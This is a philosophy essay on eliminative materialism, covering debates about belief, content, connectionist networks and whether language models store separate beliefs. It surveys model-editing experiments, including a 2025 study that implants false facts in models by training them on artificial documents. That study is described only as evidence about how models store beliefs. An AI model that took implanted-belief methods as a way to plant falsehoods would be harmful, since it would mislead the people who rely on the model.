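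An exception would be if people never meant their belief reports literally. Philosophers known as mental fictionalists treat these reports as a kind of make-believe. Ramsey asks us to imagine a defence lawyer who argues that her client can't have acted on the beliefs the prosecution alleges, because beliefs aren't real. Most of us would find this absurd, which suggests that we take beliefs to be real.

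### Twenty-five centuries of stagnation

Churchland also argues that folk psychology is a bad theory because it explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, creativity, differences in intelligence, or how anyone catches a fly ball on the run. Learning is a particular problem because folk psychology treats it as acquiring and storing propositional attitudes, but infants first have to learn how to handle propositional attitudes at all.

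Churchland also counts folk psychology's history against it. People once explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy. They now apply folk psychology literally only to themselves and the higher animals, and he thinks they explain behaviour hardly better with it than Sophocles did. Meanwhile, physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience have grown together into a single account of human beings that has no place for folk psychology. Churchland concludes that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is false.

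Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, and other critics reply that a theory can leave a great deal unexplained without being false. Horgan and Woodward also deny that folk psychology is stagnant, since it has stimulated fruitful research in scientific psychology. Both replies are good. A theory of the tides isn't false just because it fails to explain earthquakes, and catching a ball may have little to do with belief. As for stagnation, Stich himself came to admit that social and developmental psychologists were making surprising discoveries using the everyday notion of belief.

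The isolation from neuroscience isn't decisive either. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* draws a comparison with genetics, arguing that classical genetics didn't reduce to molecular genetics and that this gave biologists no reason to eliminate classical genetics.

Other defenders argue that folk psychology is often right, and that the best explanation is that it is roughly true. The Churchlands answer that popular theories tend to look successful until a rival comes along, because people overlook their failures. This warning is fair, but it is more persuasive about predictions we could make from habit alone, such as that a driver will stop at a red light, than about the prediction that the husband will come home with his boss and a bottle of wine. It is hard to see how anyone could predict that so easily without supposing that he knows what he has promised and means to do it.

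Functionalists don't expect discoveries about neurons to displace beliefs, because they define beliefs by their causal roles. Churchland responds with an analogy to alchemy. On one version of alchemy, metals are shiny and melt when heated because a spirit called mercury inhabits them. A stubborn alchemist could have answered the new chemistry by redefining "ensouled by mercury" as a functional state, the disposition to reflect light, melt under heat and combine with certain other substances. No discovery about atoms would then refute him, but alchemy would still be a terrible theory.

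Churchland is right that almost any theory could be defended in this way, so giving a category a functional definition doesn't show that it is useful. But his example also counts against him. Lead is ensouled by mercury on the new definition, because it reflects light and melts. The alchemist's category applies to real things, even though it is useless to chemists. If belief is like that, people have beliefs even if science has no use for the category.

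### Could a belief lack content?

In *Eliminative Materialism: Going Concern or Passing Fancy?*, Wright (1993) treats each type of propositional attitude as a pair of an attitude, such as believing, and a content. On this view, anyone who denies that content is real must also deny that belief is. In *Transcendentalism About Content*, Devitt (1990) says that everyone in the debate about whether eliminativism refutes itself agrees that a belief must have truth conditions. Hutto rejects this requirement, and in 1979 Stich thought that our everyday concept of belief left the matter open.

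Fodor thought science would vindicate folk psychology if it found states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely obey the folk generalisations. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that his own hypothesis of sentences in the head would, if true, vindicate folk psychology in this way.

A state without content can keep its causal powers, but it can't be true or false. It also can't easily fit the folk generalisations, because these are about content. At best it can fit formal counterparts of them, as our imaginary creature's states did. So content matters to two of Fodor's conditions. But he offered the conditions as jointly sufficient for vindicating folk psychology, and it doesn't follow that a state must meet all of them to be a belief.

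Stich left the question open because of animals and people whose states we can't put into words. Staying neutral is harder if no state has content, because an ordinary belief report says what someone believes. Apparently, then, no such report is true of Sydney or of anyone else. Insisting that she has beliefs although there is nothing she believes would be like insisting that she has debts although she owes nobody anything.

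Stich's 1983 account of belief reports gives one way to deny that beliefs have content without denying that there are beliefs. On this account, a belief report only compares the believer's state with one the speaker might be in. Two states could be similar in their causal roles, and in the states that surround them, even if neither had a truth condition. The report could then be true even if the state it describes could be neither true nor false. Someone who thinks that a "that"-clause only labels a state, as a number labels a temperature, could say the same.

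The inference from "no content" to "no beliefs" depends partly on what belief reports mean. These reports probably attribute content. If Sydney believes that there is beer in the refrigerator and there is none, people conclude that she is wrong, which would be strange if the clause "that there is beer in the refrigerator" were only a label for her state.

### Demons, light and consumption

Even if nothing matches the folk description of belief, beliefs may still exist. Physicists radically changed their description of light without concluding that there was no such thing, whereas the development of modern medicine led people to stop believing in demons. One difference is that electromagnetic radiation comes from lamps, enters the eye and makes things visible, as people already thought light did.

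Churchland thinks the correct account of cognition will resemble folk psychology about as much as modern chemistry resembles alchemy. In one of his imagined futures, neuroscientists describe brain states as solids in a space of four or five dimensions. A sentence that someone confidently accepts is a flat projection of one of these solids and leaves out most of its structure. He counts this as a case of elimination, but it sounds more like the discovery that light is electromagnetic waves. If a definite brain state lies behind each thing a person confidently says, we could reasonably conclude that beliefs are much richer than we thought.

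Jackson and Pettit, in *In Defence of Folk Psychology*, deny that it might turn out that there are no beliefs and desires, as it turned out that there was no phlogiston. Ramsey lists them among those who think that folk psychology claims very little about the inside of the head, and so is compatible with most of what neuroscientists might find. This view protects beliefs from surprising discoveries about the brain. It helps less against the argument that nothing has content, since even a modest folk psychology presumably says that beliefs can be true or false.

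Showing that a category is empty also differs from breaking it up. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that scientists should stop using the category of emotion because it lumps together automatic reactions such as fear, more complicated states such as jealousy, and reactions that are largely products of a culture. He doesn't deny that people are afraid or jealous. Ramsey, in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, calls this "category dissolution" and argues that people are wrong to describe it as eliminativism. Dropping a word is different from both. Doctors no longer diagnose consumption, but the patients they once diagnosed with it did have an illness, which we now call tuberculosis.

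For the same reason, Ramsey doesn't count Stich's 1983 proposal as truly eliminativist. He adds that if the best science described states with causal roles similar to those of beliefs, we might regard folk psychology as partly vindicated, although it would sometimes disagree with the science.

Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, objects that this gets the history backwards. On this reading, Quine, Feyerabend, Rorty and Stich were mainly giving advice about when science should lead us to revise, replace or drop a psychological category. Any conclusion about what exists came afterwards and depended on how the science turned out. Tümkaya also complains that hardly any of the famous eliminativists would count as eliminativists under Ramsey's definition.

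That may well be historically accurate, and it would explain why the early writers often seemed undecided about whether mental states were unreal. But it doesn't support the conclusion that Sydney has no beliefs, because that is a claim about what exists, and advice about how to do science can't establish it.

### Does "belief" refer to anything?

Stich later doubted that there was any principled way to decide whether beliefs are like demons or like light. He argued in a 1991 paper, and again in his 1996 book *Deconstructing the Mind*, that eliminativists rely on undefended assumptions about reference.

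On one theory of reference, a word refers to whatever fits the theory in which it occurs, as in Lewis's detective story, so if the theory is bad enough, the word refers to nothing. On another, a word refers to whatever people were in contact with when they began to use it, so they can be talking about something real even if almost everything they believe about it is false. The Greeks who took the stars for holes in the heavens were still talking about the stars. On this second theory, "belief" may refer to brain states that have no content, in which case beliefs exist.

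Neither theory gives the right answer in every case. The people who first talked about demons were in contact with real seizures, yet we don't say that demons turned out to be seizures. And if reference depends on fit, we need to know how much error is too much, which nobody has been able to say. People also have conflicting intuitions about imaginary cases. Stich concluded that there is often no clear answer to whether scientists have shown that something doesn't exist or only redescribed it. Ramsey points out that this is as awkward for someone who wants to show that beliefs exist as it is for an eliminativist.

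Ramsey replies that we don't need a theory of reference to know that "demon" and "black bile" refer to nothing. If disagreement about a distinction were reason enough to give it up, we would also have to stop distinguishing causes from non-causes. He is right that some words are empty, but that doesn't settle whether "belief" would be empty if the states behind our behaviour had the causes and effects we expect but no truth conditions. That case falls somewhere between demons and light, and Stich's doubts about it seem justified.

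Someone who denies that anything has content has a further difficulty. If no word refers to anything, then "belief" doesn't refer, but neither does "oxygen", so she can't use a failure of reference to explain what is wrong with beliefs in particular. She would do better to say simply that there are no beliefs, though many critics think she can't consistently say even that.

### Cognitive suicide

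Broad raised an objection of this kind in 1925. If mental states are unreal, people who think they have them are making a mistake, but misjudging something is itself a mental state. Baker later described the denial of belief as "cognitive suicide". Devitt sets out and rejects the simplest version of the charge, in which an eliminativist sincerely says "There are no beliefs". According to this argument, anyone who sincerely says something believes it, so she believes that there are no beliefs. Then there is at least one belief, and she is wrong.

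This wouldn't show that her claim contradicts itself. "Nobody ever writes in English" is consistent, since it would be true if English had never been written down, even though anyone who writes the sentence makes it false. The argument assumes that every sincere assertion expresses a belief. That assumption is part of the folk psychology the eliminativist rejects, so she will want to describe what she is doing in some other way.

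Churchland makes this point with a parallel that he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people thought that a substance called vital spirit distinguished the living from the dead. In the parallel, someone denies that vital spirit exists. A defender replies that if she is right, she has no vital spirit and must be dead, so her words are meaningless noise. This reply plainly assumes the theory of life that she rejects.

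The parallel is a good answer to the simple argument, but it doesn't support eliminativism, because the critics of vital spirit needed more than consistency to be right. They also needed a better account of what living things are.

Devitt, who believes in content, similarly thinks eliminativists need a very strong argument against folk psychology and another way to describe, explain and predict what people do and say. For example, they should be able to tell a real utterance from gibberish without mentioning truth or reference. He thinks no eliminativist has come close to providing either the argument or the alternative, so he finds eliminativism implausible but not incoherent.

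Churchland tries to show that we can at least imagine a replacement. In one scenario, neuroscientists invent a new system of communication that everyone uses within two generations. Its strings of signs, which he calls "übersatzen", are neither true nor false and have no logical relations to one another. In another, implants link different people's brains, much as a cable of about 200 million fibres links the two halves of one brain. He estimates that this cable can carry more than 200 million bits per second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English.

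People with these implants might stop using sentences, but their signals could still have content. If one player's signal sent her teammate to the wrong end of the rink, we would naturally say that the signal had misinformed the teammate, however little it resembled a sentence.

### Boghossian's argument

*The status of content* (Boghossian 1990) offers a stronger argument, about content and not just belief. Boghossian thinks the best arguments against mental content apply equally well to language. If so, anyone who accepts them must also deny that sentences have truth conditions, and must then give some account of sentences that attribute truth conditions, such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". Littlejohn's (2009) review of Boghossian's collected papers, *Content and Justification*, summarises the two options Boghossian considers.

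If she says that all such sentences are false, she still implies that they have truth conditions, because a false sentence is one whose truth condition isn't met.

An eliminativist might instead say that attributions of content don't state facts, as some philosophers say about moral judgements. Boghossian argues that this commits her to two incompatible views of truth. Whether a sentence is true depends partly on its truth condition. If there are no facts about truth conditions, there are no facts about which sentences are true, so truth isn't a real property. But she also says that some meaningful statements are neither true nor false. On a thin, or *deflationary*, view of truth, calling "Snow is white" true just means saying that snow is white, and every meaningful statement is true or false in that sense. So she must mean a more substantial kind of truth, and must therefore think that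 truth is a real property.

Devitt and Rey (1991), in *Transcending Transcendentalism*, reply that she can use two notions of truth. *Robust* truth is a property that helps to explain how thought and language work, and she denies that anything has it. Thin truth is only a convenience. It allows someone who has forgotten what Goldbach's conjecture says to agree with it by saying "Goldbach's conjecture is true", and the eliminativist can go on using it. They consider three things she might say about sentences that attribute robust truth conditions:

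| What she might say about these sentences | Is it coherent? | Is she committed to it? |
|---|---|---|
| They are all false in the thin sense | Yes | Yes |
| They are all false in the robust sense | No | No |
| They have no robust truth conditions themselves | Yes | Yes |

Boghossian conceded that in his original argument he had overlooked the possibility of calling the sentences false in the thin sense. Calling them robustly false would be incoherent, but someone who thinks nothing is robustly true or false has no reason to call them that. She can also deny that the sentences have robust truth conditions without supposing that anything is robustly true, just as an atheist can say that nothing is divine.

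Wright also concludes that the argument fails. It produces a contradiction only if "true" has the same sense throughout, which Boghossian assumed and his opponent can deny. But Wright thinks this denial creates a problem for the opponent he has in mind, a milder eliminativist who keeps talking about beliefs and meanings because it is useful but denies that such talk states facts. Her own view is about which sentences state facts, and so about what kind of content they have. It therefore implies that it doesn't state a fact either. It can be correct only in some weaker sense, perhaps as an opinion about what is funny can be, and then even impressive arguments for it may not give other people much reason to agree. Her position is uncomfortable, though not contradictory, if she appeals to science to support it.

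The eliminativist still needs an account of language that doesn't use truth conditions. Devitt and Rey mention attempts by Quine, who tried to explain language in terms of behaviour, and by Churchland, who developed a state-space semantics. Devitt suggests that the eliminativist might criticise sentences as disconfirmed instead of false. She would then have to explain how an experiment can disconfirm a sentence that has no truth conditions. That looks difficult, but nobody has shown that it is impossible.

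### Who has to answer the charge?

None of this affects content-blind classification. A psychologist who labels people's states with uninterpreted formulas can still believe what she writes, and what she writes can be true. She claims only that her laws don't refer to content, which leaves open whether the states have any.

Hutto doesn't refute himself either, because he thinks people who have learned a language, himself included, have contentful beliefs. He still has to explain why words can have content if a rat's brain states can't.

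Someone who holds that contentful states exist but never explain behaviour can say that she believes her theory, but not that she published it because she believed it.

Rosenberg has the most to explain, since he denies that thoughts or words have content. He can avoid contradicting himself by using "true" only in the thin sense. But he cites research on rats as evidence for his view, and he needs to explain how sentences reporting it can support a conclusion if none of them has a truth condition. Until he does, his readers have better reason to think they have beliefs than to accept his argument that they don't.

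## Networks that store no separate beliefs

People ordinarily assume that beliefs have content and that they are separate items, so that one of a person's beliefs can lead her to act while the others do nothing. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, attack the second assumption. They describe a kind of artificial neural network that stores information about many propositions without storing any of it as a separate belief. They argue that if human memory works the same way, there are no beliefs. Someone could accept this argument and still think that the network's information has content, for example that it is about dogs and cats and is true.

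### Two reasons and one action

Ramsey and colleagues use the term *propositional modularity* for a cluster of claims they find in folk psychology. Beliefs and other propositional attitudes are *functionally discrete*, roughly meaning that a person can gain, lose or act on one without the others. Each can be interpreted as having a particular content, such as that dogs have fur. Each also helps cause other attitudes and, in the end, behaviour.

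Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do either at her office. Each desire would be enough to take her there, but which one she acted on is a question of fact. On the common-sense view, she could have gone on a particular morning only because she wanted to see her assistant. In that case, her desire to send e-mail was real but played no part in her going, although it might have taken her to the office if she hadn't wanted to see him.

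Inferences work the same way. The butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume that he used one, the other, or both.

According to common sense, people can also lose beliefs one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan points out that this can't be strictly right, because a man who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something. But she grants that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity.

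Most psychological models of memory before the late 1980s fitted this picture. In one well-known kind, each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can check whether a given search of memory activated the node for "cats have paws", and can delete that node without changing anything else.

### Sixteen propositions in one network

The neural networks at issue consist of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and a number of its own called a *bias*, and converts the total into an activation value.

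Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, which has 16 input units, one output unit, and four hidden units between them. They coded each of 16 propositions as a string of 16 ones and zeros, in which the first eight digits stand for an animal and the last eight for a feature attributed to it. Ten of the propositions were true and six were false. The table shows four of the 16, plus one that the researchers added later for a second network.

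| Proposition | Animal | Feature | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | 0 (false) |
| Fish have eggs (added) | 11110000 | 11001000 | 1 (true) |

They trained the network by back-propagation, a procedure that compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts all the weights and biases slightly to reduce the error. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalized to propositions outside the training set, giving the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

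If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, Network A has 68 weights and five biases. Those 73 numbers hold all its information about dogs, cats and fish, but no single number or small group of them records that dogs have fur. Each proposition depends on many weights, which are also used for many other propositions. So Ramsey and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part when the network responded to "Cats have fur".

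They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In the older kind of model, Network B would have differed from Network A by one extra node. Networks A and B differ in many places, and the differences don't correspond systematically to the added proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues draw another argument from the second network. In common-sense psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur form a psychological kind, about which we can generalise. But countless networks could store the information that dogs have fur, each with its own weights. Ramsey and colleagues think these networks have nothing in common that can be described in the terms of network theory.

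This second argument looks weaker now than it did in 1990. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on connectionism, the research programme that models the mind with such networks, Laakso and Cottrell later found that networks with different structures developed strongly similar patterns of activation when trained on the same task. Two networks can therefore differ in all their weights and still be measurably similar. This way of comparing networks may work less well for people, since two people's information about their grandmothers, for example, differs so much that the measured similarity would be low. Aydede's doubts about matching causal roles across people raise much the same problem.

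### What the argument assumes

The main argument has four steps:

1. According to common sense, beliefs are separate states, and one can cause an inference or action while others stay idle.
2. Networks like A and B contain no such states.
3. So nothing in these networks is a belief as common sense understands beliefs.
4. So if such networks are the best account of human memory, there are no beliefs.

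The conclusion depends on human memory working like Network A. Ramsey and colleagues offer no evidence that it does, and say it was too early to tell. They expect some readers to argue in reverse that, since people obviously have beliefs, human memory can't work this way. The argument also applies only to networks offered as theories of thinking itself. It doesn't threaten belief if a network only implements a more traditional psychology, as circuits run a computer program.

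Critics complained that the networks were toys. Nobody had shown that one could learn thousands of propositions this way, and a person who hears where the car keys are doesn't need retraining on everything else she knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions the objection that networks in which activity flows only from input to output are too weak to explain even short-term memory. These complaints don't refute a conditional claim, but they gave people a reason to ignore it. Large language models have removed much of that reason, because they store an enormous amount of information in their weights and can also use a fact that appears only in the text they are given, without retraining.

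Another objection is that something else in the network could be a belief. One candidate is the pattern of activity in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues answer that this pattern exists only while the network is processing that input, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials and seldom think about it. The belief might instead be the network's lasting *disposition* to produce the pattern. A disposition can persist as a belief does, but this doesn't solve the problem raised by the Clouseau example. All the dispositions rest on the same weights, so it is unclear what it would mean for his disposition concerning the train to cause his conclusion while his disposition concerning the hotel played no part.

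### Separate facts in shared weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon concede that Network A might store separate beliefs in a hidden code. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence all over its memory, and yet a programmer who understands the system can erase that sentence and no other. They say that discovering such a code in the network would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics have to show that one is likely, not just possible.

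Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, claim to have a concrete counterexample. They take the argument to depend on the idea that when the units and connections encoding one piece of information are active, everything else encoded in them must be active too. Egan describes their network as very simple, with a single representation, spread over the network, that can be added or removed.

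An even simpler example (not theirs) shows how this is possible. A network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and one output, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The input (1, 1) represents a question about one proposition, and (1, −1) represents a question about another. An output of 1 means "true", and 0 means that the network has nothing stored about the proposition.

| What the network stores | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
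|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposition only | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Second proposition only | ½ | −½ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each weight in the last row is the sum of the weights above it. Adding the second proposition to a network that already stores the first changes both weights but not the answer to the first question. The second proposition contributes ½ × 1 + (−½) × 1 = 0 to that answer, even though the network computes the answer using both of the weights that store the proposition.

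The fact that all the weights differ, or that all of them are active, doesn't show that the network stores nothing separately. Each proposition has its own direction in the space of possible weights. A defender of the 1990 argument could object that the network therefore isn't truly distributed. That may be a fair point about the word "distributed", but such a direction is the kind of hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues said would undermine their argument.

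The example works because the two inputs are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them place by place and adding the results gives zero. If the second question were (1, 0) instead, a network storing only the first proposition would already answer ½. Adding ½ to *w*₁ would raise that answer to 1, but it would also raise the answer to the first question from 1 to 1½. The inputs to Network A overlap a great deal, since the codes for all three animals begin with 11, and its hidden layer complicates matters further. Network A may really have no separate parts. People have to examine the internal workings of any other network to find out whether it does.

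### Clark's test and Stich's answer

Andy Clark thinks we can say which belief caused an action without finding a separate state for each belief. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich sets out Clark's proposal and replies to it. For Clark, a belief helped to cause a person's action if the person wouldn't have acted that way without it. If you see a car crash and dial 999, your belief that there was a crash is a cause, because you wouldn't have called without it. Your belief that cats have fur is not a cause, since you would have called anyway. We can apply this test even to a network whose storage is, in Clark's phrase, "inextricably mushy".

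Stich answers that the test fails when a person has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test then implies that the belief about the train was not a cause, although it was. Stich adds that such cases are not unusual, because people often have several sets of beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

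This is a good objection, and it is hard to repair the test without giving up what made it attractive. We could ask what would have happened if Clouseau had lost the belief about the train just as he was using it, too late for the other belief to take over. But that question makes sense only if something could remove one belief and leave the other in place, which is close to the separateness Clark hoped to do without.

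### What common sense promises

Other critics reject the first step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on eliminative materialism, Dennett and John Heil think folk psychology requires much less discrete inner structure than Ramsey and colleagues suppose. Dennett finds it curious that anyone would try to refute folk psychology by showing that Jerry Fodor is mistaken. In *Beyond Eliminativism* (1989), Clark argued that a good high-level description can group together physically different mechanisms, so "believes that dogs have fur" might be a useful category even if it picks out no discrete state in anyone's processing.

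In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Radu Bogdan puts the objection as a dilemma. He allows that if people have separate, causally active beliefs, something in the head must produce them. On a weak reading, common sense requires only this, and a network could produce the beliefs. On a strong reading, it also requires the machinery to have a separate part for each belief. Discoveries about networks could then refute common sense, but Bogdan sees no evidence that the strong reading is correct. He adds that connectionism "would win hands down" if we went by what we notice in ourselves when our minds wander, which is a flow of loose, half-formed associations.

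Egan grants more than Dennett does. She accepts that folk psychology is a theory about the inner causes of behaviour, and denies only that a cause described at one level must be a distinct item at the level below. For example, geneticists say that a certain gene causes sickle-cell anaemia. The gene has a distinct effect on the body, even though the chemical structure that makes it up may have no special significance in biochemistry.

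Her analogy shows that a belief spread across a whole network could still be a cause. But Alice's case requires that one belief could be a cause while another, spread across the same weights, was not, and the analogy doesn't yet show how. If Alice walks straight to her assistant's desk and leaves without touching her computer, we can tell from her behaviour which desire moved her, and Dennett could say that nothing more is needed. If she does both errands, her behaviour may not show which desire moved her, but most people would still think there was an answer, perhaps one that Alice could give. So people do seem to assume some separateness among causes. They don't assume anything about where in the head those causes are, so a direction in the space of weights would do as well as a node.

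### Do language models represent anything?

In 2007 Ramsey went further and argued that networks of this sort contain no inner representations at all, so the 1990 paper had conceded too much. Computer scientists, by contrast, call nearly everything between a network's input and its output a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes Ramsey's complaint that this usage is "utterly vacuous" and tries to give the word a stricter sense.

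The question for Yetman is what kind of process produces a language model's answers. On one view, the model has memorised a huge amount of text and looks up a likely continuation, with some randomness, as if from a table. On the other, it forms internal stand-ins for features of its input or of the world and works out its answer from them. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for a state *R* of a system to represent a feature *z*:

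- **Information.** *R* carries information about *z*.
- **Exploitability.** The system can use that information.
- **Behaviour.** Using it enables the system to behave, in matters to do with *z*, in a way that survives small changes in circumstances.
- **Role.** *R* is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman measures information by how much less uncertain we are about one variable once we know another:

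*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *z*)

Here *H*(*R*) is the entropy of *R*, which measures how widely its probability is spread over its possible values, and *H*(*R* | *z*) is the entropy that remains once we know *z*. Suppose half of all sentences are about dogs, *z* is whether a given sentence is one of them, and *R* is a unit that is either on or off. If the unit is on for exactly the sentences about dogs, it carries one bit of information about *z*. If it is on for nine in ten sentences about dogs and off for nine in ten of the others, it carries about 0.53 bits. If it switches on and off at random, it carries none.

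Carrying information isn't enough to make something a representation. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink available at the printer's. Someone who finds her way with the map uses the information about the streets but not the information about the ink. Someone who only mops up milk with it uses neither. Unlike Shea, Yetman doesn't require a representation to lead to success, because someone who held the map the wrong way round would reliably get lost but would still have a map.

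Yetman argues that the look-up explanation fails in some important cases, leaving representations as the only plausible explanation. A vocabulary of only 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, so no model could store a literal table with an entry for each. A defender of look-up must therefore say that the model matches new text to *similar* text it has seen. But then something inside the model has to register which similarities matter, and that begins to look like a representation.

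The four conditions may still be too easy to meet. Ramsey's firing pin seems to meet all of them, since what the pin does reliably determines whether the rifle fires. To exclude it, Yetman would have to rely on a point the paper shares with Shea, that positing representations is justified when they unify explanations of behaviour. The rifle's behaviour can be explained without that unification.

Even if Yetman is right that language models have representations, they might not have beliefs. Yetman takes no position on whether they have beliefs, or on whether their representations are of the world or only of text. A model could represent dogs and fur, and use both representations constantly, without having a separate state for the proposition that dogs have fur.

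### Reading a fact out and using it

Researchers often train a simple classifier on a network's internal activations to see whether some fact can be recovered from them. If it can, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

A network can pass that test and still lack propositional modularity. If the change affects every answer about dogs, the network uses the information, but not as a separate unit. For the network to have a belief in the sense of Ramsey and colleagues, a researcher should be able to change one fact without changing unrelated ones, and the network should then use the changed fact in the right inferences.

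Early experiments on language models seemed to come close. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) gave a model prompts such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands. They added random noise to the model's encoding of the name, which spoiled the answer, and then restored the original internal values a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The decisive values were mostly in the middle layers, at the end of the name. They then changed one table of weights in one of these layers so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Their method treats the table as a larger version of the two-weight network above. It adds a pattern tied to one input, chosen to change the responses to other inputs as little as possible.

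Two studies from 2023 made this look less like editing a belief. Peter Hase and colleagues found that searching for a fact's location gave almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. They could change a fact by altering weights in places where, judging by the search, it wasn't stored. Roi Cohen and colleagues used about 5,000 edits to test whether a model's answers about related facts changed as they should. For instance, if a model now names a different woman as a man's mother, its answers about his siblings should change too. The editing methods of the time didn't make such changes consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

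In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model believes a fact that researchers have implanted. They checked whether the fact affected answers to questions several steps removed from it, whether it survived when someone challenged the model or told it to examine its own answer, and whether it looked similar in the model's activations to things learned in the ordinary way. Direct edits to the weights and simple prompting both did badly. Further training on many artificial documents that took the fact for granted often did well, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

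A failure to draw consequences is weak evidence that a model lacks a belief. Ramsey and colleagues note that a person can believe for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom. But if an edit to a model changes its answer to one question and almost nothing else, the simplest explanation is that the edit changed one way the model reaches that answer, not a state the model uses whenever the fact matters.

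Training on documents has shown that a model can acquire a single new fact and then reason with it much as a person would, something critics said networks couldn't do. But the training adjusts a great many weights at once, as Ramsey and colleagues did when they trained Network B, so we can't learn much from its success about whether the model stores the fact separately.

The Clouseau example could be turned into a more direct test. Researchers could train a model on two facts, either of which alone would show that the butler is lying, and ask it for a verdict. While the model works out its answer, they would suppress whatever carries one fact and check whether it can still reach the verdict from the other, then repeat the test with the facts swapped. If they can do this reliably, with many facts and without disturbing others, the second step of the 1990 argument is false of that model. The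 editing experiments don't establish this, but they don't support the claim that such models store no separate beliefs either.

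## Attributing beliefs to language models

In the party game Werewolf, most of the players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. Suppose a language model reads the transcript of a game and, when asked whether a player called Jamie is a werewolf, answers "probably". It is natural to say the model believes that Jamie is probably a werewolf, but this claim can be stronger or weaker. People who make it mean at least that the model has a belief-like state, which affects how it would vote, bet and reason about the game. They may also mean that the English words "Jamie is probably a werewolf" correctly report the state's content. Or they may mean that the state has content of its own, so that it would be true or false even if nobody interpreted the model's output.

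### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief can account for a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- A profile of a patient from an American health survey. The model has to judge whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
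- The transcript of a Werewolf game between language models, as a player who isn't a werewolf would see it. The model has to judge whether a certain other player is one.
- A description of a social science experiment. The model has to judge whether the average result was higher in one condition than in the other.

Nine models each received 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts ask for a probability, as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision. One of these asks only for the decision, such as whether the model would vote to eliminate Jamie if this were the last vote of the game. The remaining 12 also tell the model when to act: four state a minimum probability, four offer a bet, and four say how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

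These three wordings are equivalent. Let *p* be the probability that Jamie is a werewolf, and suppose a bet wins two points if Jamie is a werewolf and loses one point if not. The bet gains points on average when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/3. The same threshold applies if sparing a werewolf is twice as bad as eliminating an innocent player. So a model with a settled degree of belief should respond the same way to the bet, to the comparison of errors, and to an instruction to act above 33.3 per cent.

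Smolin and Wilder assume that one hidden number, *z*, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they use this formula:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*)

Here *a* = 1 means the model's answer is yes, and logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). They estimate α and β for each decision and require β to be positive so that a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely.

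Suppose, for example, that α = −2.77 and β = 4 for the decision to eliminate Jamie. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when the right-hand side is zero. This happens when logit(*z*) = 2.77/4 ≈ 0.69, so *z* ≈ 0.67.

| *z* | logit(*z*) | α + β · logit(*z*) | Chance of voting to eliminate Jamie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −2.77 | about 0.06 |
| 0.67 | 0.69 | about 0 | about 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.78 | about 0.94 |

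With β = 1 and α = −0.69, the threshold would be the same but the model would be much less decisive. It would vote to eliminate Jamie about 33 per cent of the time at *z* = 0.5 and about 67 per cent of the time at *z* = 0.8.

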